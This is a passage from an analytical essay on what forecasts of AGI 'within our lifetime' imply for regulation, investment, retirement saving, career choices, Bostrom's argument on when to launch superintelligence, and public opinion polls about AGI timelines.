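If the argument relies on the date, it needs further premises, such as that harm after our lifetime matters less. On average, a 70-year-old will live until 2042, and a baby born this year until about 2105. A 70-year-old who says "not in my lifetime" could be right even if AGI arrives during the 63 years in between, and few grandparents would say that those years don't matter.

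A speaker could instead assume that preparing is quick, so people can safely wait until AGI is near. Waiting is safe only if people can tell when AGI is near and are likely to get enough warning to finish preparing. Suppose preparing takes 20 years. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a date of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, so a planner who trusted it would have decided to start in 2040. The survey of December 2024 gave a date of 2042, which means the planner should have started in 2022.

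Sceptics can also point to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Barfield, more than three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. But that judgement is about only one method, and a different one could take five or fifty years to find. Russell also thought that AGI needed new ideas, yet he still expected it in his children's lifetime.

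The argument also assumes that attention to AGI reduces attention to present harm. Newspaper space and research budgets are limited, but some measures would help with both. *What does the public think about AI* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports that 62 per cent of respondents in a British poll of 2,000 adults in March 2023 supported a new agency to regulate new AI models. Such an agency could test models for discrimination and for more dangerous abilities.

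### Investing and regulating

An investor who buys shares after hearing that AGI is coming is also assuming that it will arrive soon enough to repay the money, that it will be profitable, and that this particular company will receive some of the profit. Barfield notes that forecasts by company leaders help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and the energy to run it. One statement he quotes, from Sam Altman of OpenAI, gives no date: "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view".

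A lifetime claim is much too weak to support spending on that scale. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, $100 paid in five years is worth $62 to them today, but $100 paid in 40 years is worth about $2. Much of the hardware would also be obsolete long before then. The chance of AGI within five years is only about 8 per cent on the LEAP figures, so an investor who accepts them would need to expect good profits from AI that falls short of AGI. Many investors may expect such profits, and they can invest without believing any forecast of AGI.

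Even a correct date for AGI's arrival would not establish which company will profit from it or who should control it. Kersting parodied companies' argument for controlling the technology as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", and added that everyone else then becomes dependent on the company. Even if AGI arrived next year and were extremely dangerous, it would not follow that the company giving the warning should run it.

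Governments can act on much less precise forecasts than investors need, if their rules don't assume a date. For example, the standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed would have models to review regardless of whether AGI is three or thirty years away. But a programme to retrain every office worker by 2030 would make sense only if AGI were close.

Acting too early also carries risks. Bostrom lists ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If governments pause too soon, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If campaigners' warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, people may stop believing them. A politician who justifies a law by saying that AGI will arrive by 2029 risks losing support for it in 2030 if AGI has not arrived. Saying "in our children's lifetime" avoids that risk, but the longer deadline makes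 it easier for opponents to ask for a delay.

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) point out in *When Will AI Transform Society* that governments may find it harder to regulate advanced AI if experts see serious risks in it but the public expects it to arrive much later.

### Planning a life

A person who believes that AGI will come in their lifetime may wonder whether to save for old age. Take a woman who is 30 in 2026 and plans to retire at 65, in 2061. Based on the LEAP figures, AGI has about a 55 per cent chance of arriving by then, which leaves about a 45 per cent chance that she will reach retirement without it.

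| | AGI by 2061 (55%) | No AGI by 2061 (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| She saves | She may have gone without things for no reason | She has a pension |
| She doesn't save | She has had more to spend and may not need a pension | She is poor in old age |

Suppose for now that AGI would make her savings unnecessary. Either choice could then turn out to be a mistake, so she has to compare how bad the two mistakes are. Saving is the better choice if being poor in old age is more than about 1.2 times (55 ÷ 45) as bad as having saved for nothing. Most people would surely say it is.

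If she were 90 per cent sure of AGI by 2061, saving would make sense only if 20 years of poverty were more than nine times as bad as a smaller car and fewer holidays. It could easily be that much worse, so she might still save. To decide, she therefore needs to know more than which outcome is more likely.

Even if AGI arrives, she may still need her savings. A system that meets LEAP's definition could do her job better than she can, and if she lost her salary she would need the money more. If savings turned out to be useless in only half of the cases where AGI arrives, she would have a 27 per cent chance of wasting her savings and a 73 per cent chance of needing them. Saving would then be the better choice even if poverty were only 0.4 times as bad as having saved for nothing.

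She can also change her mind later, and this is easier if she has saved. She can start spending her savings if AGI looks close when she is 50, but if she hasn't saved and AGI still looks distant, she will have to catch up. At a return of 4 per cent a year after inflation, she would need to save $2.19 at 50 for every $1 she didn't save at 30 to have the same amount at 65.

Deciding whether to study for a degree requires a forecast over a shorter period than a lifetime. On the LEAP figures, a student who starts a four-year degree now has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing AGI before graduating, and a 22 per cent chance of seeing it within ten years of graduating. A degree that pays for itself in a decade is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who trusts those figures. If the laboratory heads are right and AGI arrives before 2030, it may already exist when the student graduates. The claim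 that AGI will arrive within the student's lifetime is consistent with both forecasts, so it doesn't help the student decide.

Careers may change long before people agree that AGI exists. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71 per cent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in August 2024. In the 2023 British poll by Dupont and colleagues, 40 per cent of workers believed that within a decade an AI could do their job better than they could, but only 30 per cent thought their job would disappear completely if that happened. Young people seem to be planning around the tools they already know. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of American Generation Z students believe they will need AI skills in their careers.

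Some people may want to wait and see what AI does to the world before having children. On the LEAP figures, a 30-year-old who waits ten years has about a 15 per cent chance of seeing AGI in that time. More likely, they will reach 40 still not knowing, and with less chance of having a child. A child born this year will probably live to see AGI on the same figures, but parents can't infer from the date alone whether AGI will make the child's life better or worse.

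### Who gains if superintelligence comes sooner

Nick Bostrom uses the length of people's lives to argue about when AI companies should launch superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call person-affecting.

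His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

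This holds for any x below about 97 per cent, the point at which average life expectancy breaks even. Bostrom does not recommend taking a risk that high. The 97 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the break-even point at 33 per cent.

He then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years. It is short if research progresses very quickly, because the risk soon falls, or barely progresses, because waiting achieves little. The best delay tends to be longer if he values distant years less than near ones, or assumes that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. In many cases he favours moving quickly to AGI and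 then pausing briefly before using it widely.

Old and young people have different interests in when superintelligence is launched. Suppose the world can launch it now at some risk, or in the mid-2040s at no risk. On the survival figures used earlier, a 70-year-old today has about a 40 per cent chance of living to the mid-2040s, a 45-year-old 89 per cent and a 20-year-old 98 per cent. If each wants only to maximise the chance of a 1,400-year life, the 70-year-old should prefer launching now at any risk below 60 per cent, the 45-year-old below 11 per cent and the 20-year-old below 2 per cent. Bostrom adds that a grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandchild's sake, but he thinks such feelings roughly cancel out because young people also care about their parents and grandparents.

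*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the related result that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

Bostrom's argument depends on lifetimes more than any of the others. If nobody could build superintelligence before 2130, hardly anyone alive today would gain from it, and the case for taking risks on their behalf would fail. AGI alone would not be enough, because people would also have to survive until the new treatments reached them. Bostrom expects medical advances from systems just short of AGI to be slow to lower death rates, because clinical trials and treating large numbers of people take time.

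In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's argument leaves out future generations, whom he and many other people care about. He also doubts that ordinary people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1 per cent as absurd. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, while Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom is 58, so he could himself miss the chance of a much longer life if superintelligence is delayed.

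Counting future generations can reverse the conclusion. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites his 2003 work, which found that very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delays reduce the risk of human extinction. In the online discussion of the paper, he replied to a critic that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", and that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy. But Haggstrom worries that policymakers will take the result as advice, and the reply does little to prevent that.

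### What the public expects

Haggstrom's condition of majority consent would be hard to meet. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI*, found that only 23 per cent of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. Another 44 per cent said they hadn't known that leading laboratories were trying.

Many people expect human-level AI fairly soon, although none of the polls below asked whether it would arrive in the respondent's own lifetime. The 2023 British poll comes closest. Its report has the heading "A human level AI within our lifetimes is no longer seen as science fiction", but the pollsters asked for a date, and the average answer was between 2030 and 2039.

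Public First, which ran that poll, also polled Americans and repeated the British survey a year later (Public First, 2024). The other figures come from YouGov (2024), Fors Connolly and colleagues' survey of Swedes, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports a survey of American adults.

| Country and year | What people forecast | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
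| UK, 2023 | Date of human-level AGI | 2030 to 2039 on average | Dupont and colleagues |
| US, 2023 | Date of human-level AGI | 2023 to 2029 on average | Public First |
| US, 2023 | Years until the first AGI | Two | *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* |
| US, 2024 | Human-level AI by the end of the 2030s | 55% expect it | Dupont and colleagues |
| UK, 2024 | Human-level AI by the end of the 2030s | 47% expect it | Public First |
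| US, 2024 | AI "eventually" more intelligent than people | 44% think it likely | YouGov |
| Sweden, 2024 | Machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28% expect it | Fors Connolly and colleagues |

These answers don't fit together well, because more Americans expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s than thought AI likely to overtake people eventually. Matching people is easier than overtaking them, but the wording probably matters too, since asking when something will happen suggests that it will. In *What Does the Public Think About AI*, a review of such polls, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they ask and when.

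Respondents may also define AGI differently from experts. The Americans who expected AGI in two years expected "human-level AI" in five, so they seem to have taken AGI to mean something less capable than a human.

The Swedish survey has the clearest method. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. They asked whether AI would lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as humans, and asked those who said yes when this would happen. Most of those respondents expected it to take more than 20 years, which was the longest option. Because that option covers both 21 years and 200, the answers don't show how many expected to live to see such machines. Slightly more respondents, 34 per cent, thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control than thought it would lead to machines that could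 do every job, so some must have expected the former without the latter.

The polls provide little evidence of how expectations of AGI vary with age. Dupont and colleagues found that British adults under 35 were more likely than older ones to think an AI could do their job better within ten years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) reports that young Americans were more negative about what AI will do over the next 20 years, while older people were more often unsure. Neither result shows that young people expect AGI sooner.

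Pollsters who asked people "Will AGI arrive in your lifetime?" would also need to ask for a date. Otherwise nobody could tell whether young and old people disagreed about the technology or just had different numbers of years left.
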